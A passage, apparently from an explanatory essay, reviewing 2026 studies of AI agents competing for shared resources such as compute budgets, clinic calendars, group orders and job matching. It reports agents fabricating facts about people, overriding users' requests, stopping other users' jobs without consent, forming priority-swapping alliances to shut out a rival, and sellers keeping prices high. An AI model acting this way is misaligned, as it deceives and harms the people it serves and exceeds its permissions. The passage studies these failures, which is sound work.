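Cancelling the benefit is a bigger obstacle. In the experiment, a place was worth 1 to every agent, so the platform could take back that amount. In the running example, the arbiter doesn't know whether going first is worth 9 or 1 to an agent. It would have to let the agent keep the benefit and charge only for the harm to others, which is Vickrey's rule.

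However, an accuracy score alone could work in the running example if an audit could establish an agent's urgency, because every possible lie in it is large. A calm agent that claims 9 is wrong by 8, so it would gain 0.5 from the lie but lose 64η, and any weight η above 0.008 would deter it. On a finer scale of urgency, agents would again gain from small exaggerations, though a single one would only move the resource between agents with nearly equal needs.

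### Agents that serve different people

Zhou and colleagues told the models what they would gain from a higher claim. Agents in ordinary use are more likely to get a request from a user who wants something done. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents in this position. Three of its four test environments make up a benchmark called MAMUBench.

They compared teams of agents with a single agent that coordinated everyone's requests. In the teams, each person had their own agent, and the agents could send each other messages. The first two rows of the table show the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible result. The clinic row shows the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without leaving a displaced patient unbooked. The last row shows how often a group order or booking respected a particular person's request.

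| Shared resource | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Testing machines before a software release | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic calendar | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |
| Group order or booking | 44% | 88% | 37% | 75% |

In the computing tests, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a budget for running AI models overnight. One group of four needed 288 million tokens for its jobs but had a budget of 100 million. One researcher needed results for a decision about a product launch on Monday. Another told her agent that Friday was "genuinely fine" and that it could postpone her jobs. A coordinator read all four researchers' messages, while each agent in a team started with only its own user's message.

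Many agents did nothing, especially in larger teams. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted in teams of 4, but only 10% did in teams of 16. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. The jobs started automatically, so an idle team could spend its budget on work that never finished. In a statistical analysis, Paliskara and colleagues linked larger teams' lower scores especially to spending on unfinished work. Teams that could not send messages did even worse, reaching 7% of the best result with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

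Adding a team leader helped at every team size, whether the leader controlled all the jobs or only gave advice. When the leader was told to rank jobs strictly by value, and not to favour agents for being responsive or cooperative, its team beat the single coordinator in groups of four and eight, but not sixteen.

A leader still has to learn the value of each job from the other agents. In the example above, the users described their needs frankly, and one volunteered to wait. If each user had called their own jobs vital, the leader would have had the same problem as any other arbiter.

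### Claims that were too weak

In the software tests, four developers each needed a change tested and merged before a release, but the testing machines could not handle all four in time. Of any two changes a team merged, the more valuable one went first only 19% to 49% of the time, compared with 97% to 100% for the coordinator.

Telling the agents the release manager's order of priority solved much of this problem, because they no longer had to compare claims. In the hardest scenario, it raised the Opus 5 team from 65% to 97% of the best result, and the Sonnet 5 team from 55% to 67%.

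Another remedy left the decision to the agents. It gave them a charter for agreeing on an order, then added a rule that they should judge value by the consequences their users had described and not argue for moving their own change down the order. The rule's wording suggests that some agents had been understating their users' needs. Adding it raised the Opus 5 team from 81% to 100% but left the Sonnet 5 team almost unchanged, at 59%. The gain for Opus 5 is uncertain because the scenario had only five runs under the new rule.

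The clinic tests contain clearer cases of agents doing too little. The calendar was full, so an agent had to move a routine appointment to fit in an urgent patient. In one scenario, a 77-year-old man on the blood thinner warfarin had started an antibiotic that could dangerously strengthen warfarin's effect, and he needed a blood test the same day.

In one version he explained all this himself. In another he asked only to postpone next week's test, and his daughter mentioned the antibiotic when she called a different agent about her inhaler. Neither caller said the matter was urgent, and an agent could recognise the urgency only by combining the two calls.

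Missing information explained only part of the failures. In 80% of the cases where the facts came from several calls and the Opus 5 team missed a patient's deadline, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. Opus 5 agents often booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5 agents more often offered an alternative, such as a place on the waiting list or advice on self-care.

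Messages between agents didn't always help either. In the comparable runs, Opus 5 teams succeeded with 81.0% of patients when they could not send messages and 69.5% when they could. Teams without messages could still pass on information through the shared calendar and patients' notes.

Three instructions fixed most of the problem: give urgent patients a same-day appointment rather than an alternative, act on information from other callers, and make the booking before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 teams and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5 teams. Both kinds of team then beat the coordinators, which had not received these instructions.

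### Invented facts about other people

The group orders give the best evidence in these tests that agents make false claims. Personal assistants shared either a food order with a spending limit or a booking whose total cost the travellers had to cover between them. Paliskara and colleagues counted a *fabrication* when an agent stated as fact something about a person that nothing in its information supported. They found at least one fabrication in 57.6% of runs with Opus 5 and 53.3% with Sonnet 5.

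These figures don't measure urgency inflation, because a fabrication could concern anyone's tastes, health or wishes and didn't have to help the agent's own user. Paliskara and colleagues did not establish that fabrications caused the poor results. Opus 5 did the judging in two passes, and nobody compared its verdicts with human ones.

In some scenarios the person had asked for less than an equal share. For example, a man with coeliac disease had left a note asking his colleagues not to spend the team's budget on expensive gluten-free meals for him and saying that two side dishes were enough. An agent that ordered him a full meal would have overridden an honest statement of low need. Agents made at least one edit that went against the person's request in 72.5% of runs with Opus 5 and 74.0% with Sonnet 5.

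A mechanism that encourages honest claims can't help if the agent placing the order never reads them. Requests usually reached the right agent's inbox, but that agent had the request in view when placing the order for only 65% of completed Opus 5 orders and 47% of completed Sonnet 5 orders.

### Trading places for free

Agents can also exploit a free way to raise another agent's priority. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had three agents, A, B and C, queue for one graphics processor. Each agent's job had a six-hour first stage and a four-hour second stage. The processor cost $30 an hour for the first 20 hours and $150 an hour after that. Each agent started with $180, enough for its first stage at the lower price, and earned $500 for completing it.

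An agent that finished a stage went to the back of the queue. It could use a "guarantee" to move one other agent to the front, but never itself. In four of six trials, A moved C ahead of B, and it never used a guarantee for B. C usually used its own guarantee for A in return. In some trials A described helping C as making an ally, and in others as a way to disrupt its competitors without giving anything up.

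When guarantees were free, A and C tended to alternate until they had used all 20 cheap hours (6 + 6 + 4 + 4). Both finished their jobs, but B could not. Huang and colleagues call this priority monopolization.

The outcome was unfair to B but not obviously wasteful, because the alliance completed two jobs and the plain queue would have completed none. Without guarantees, the three first stages would have used 18 of the 20 cheap hours. No agent could have fitted a second stage into the remaining two, and at the higher price it would have cost $600, more than any agent had.

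A fee of $80 per guarantee broke up the alliance after A had finished. Huang and colleagues report that this led to fewer monopolization failures. At the stated prices, however, the breakup came too late for B, because its first stage needed six cheap hours and only four were left.

Six trials are too few to show how often such alliances would form. But the experiment does show a weakness in a rule that only stops agents from promoting themselves, since two agents can promote each other without saying anything false about their own urgency.

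### When honesty is the best choice

Even when a mechanism makes honesty the best strategy, models might still lie if they don't understand it, as people often do. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one version, five job seekers each submitted a ranking of five companies to a program that matched each seeker with one company.

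Under a rule called *deferred acceptance*, each job seeker applies to their first choice. Each company provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. A company can later drop its applicant for one it likes better, and this continues until everyone has a place. Applying to a favourite first never hurts a job seeker's chances elsewhere, so a false ranking can't help them.

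People often submit false rankings even when honesty is their best strategy. In the experiment that Hoshino and colleagues used for comparison, only 45% to 55% of participants were honest under deferred acceptance. The language models they tested were honest substantially more often, although the models' instructions did not say that honesty was the best strategy.

The same was true of a modified rule that removes some applications that block other people without helping the applicant, then repeats the process. Under this rule, an applicant can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking. Hoshino and colleagues had therefore predicted that the models would be less honest than people, 65% to 70% of whom were honest. The models were more honest, even though they knew everyone's preferences and so had the information they needed to manipulate the result.

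So the agents can't have been honest only because they correctly calculated that lying wouldn't help them. They may tend to submit the ranking they receive. GPT-5.2 ran with its reasoning switched off, which may have made it less likely to look for a lie that would help it.

The models also made the opposite mistake. Under a third rule, *top trading cycles*, job seekers exchange the places for which they have priority. False rankings can't help them here either, and honest rankings always give a result that is Pareto-efficient for the job seekers. Yet in some settings fewer than half of the results were efficient, so at least one job seeker must have submitted a false ranking in each inefficient case.

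The experiment suggests that a designer can't assume models will respond correctly to a truthful mechanism just because in theory they should, though models may do so more reliably than people. It doesn't directly test claims of urgency, because the job seekers rank companies and have no obvious top claim that they would all like to make.

### Incentives, training and instructions

Stated incentives have the clearest effect, because Zhou and colleagues kept the model and its material the same and changed only the payoff. But the payoffs were numbers in a task description, and a language model can't spend them. The model may have treated a benefit for winning as an instruction to win, and the experiment can't distinguish that from wanting the benefit.

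This difference matters less to the designer of a shared system than it might seem, because changing the payoffs changed the reports either way. It matters more when the agents' owners write the instructions, because an owner who tells an agent to finish on time no matter what may override the payoffs the platform describes.

The effect of training is harder to isolate in language models. Cao and colleagues could change the reward of a small network and watch its messages become informative, but the newer experiments only compare models, without retraining any in this way. In the computing tests, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so an average of 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never did. The agents had the same tools and requests, so training probably explains some of the gap, but the models also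 ran with different reasoning settings.

Making models better judges of their own accuracy would not be enough to stop them overstating their claims. When Zhou and colleagues let agents discuss and revise their confidence, the average squared error of that confidence fell from 0.414 to 0.198. A program then chose the reports that maximised each agent's payoff, which combined a benefit for winning with an accuracy score. Those reports still differed from the improved beliefs by 0.221 on average.

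Instructions can have large effects, but not always the intended ones. Huang and colleagues simulated a market with three sellers, who could message each other and earned more if prices stayed high. With basic instructions, prices rose or stayed high in one of five runs. This happened in no runs when the sellers were advised to value long-term returns, but in three when they were also given a patient, reward-seeking personality. The samples were tiny, and none of the instructions mentioned collusion. Across their experiments on competition, Huang and colleagues found that warnings and appeals to fairness often failed to stop agents from exploiting the rules when doing so still benefited them.

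The clinic instructions worked better, perhaps because they asked agents to do more for their own patients without asking them to give anything up. In the group food orders, Paliskara and colleagues tried house rules that included asking another person's agent before changing that person's items. The share of runs with an edit against someone's request barely changed for Opus 5, at 73.4%, but fell from 74.0% to 58.0% for Sonnet 5. Fabrications stayed about as common as before. The printed rules for these orders didn't mention fabrication, so the experiment didn't test whether telling agents to stop making things up would work.

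Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group orders and blocked each agent from placing the order until it had read its messages. The new order respected the person's request in 73.1% of Opus 5 runs and 62.3% of Sonnet 5 runs, compared with 45.5% and 30.3% when they reran the same orders without the block.
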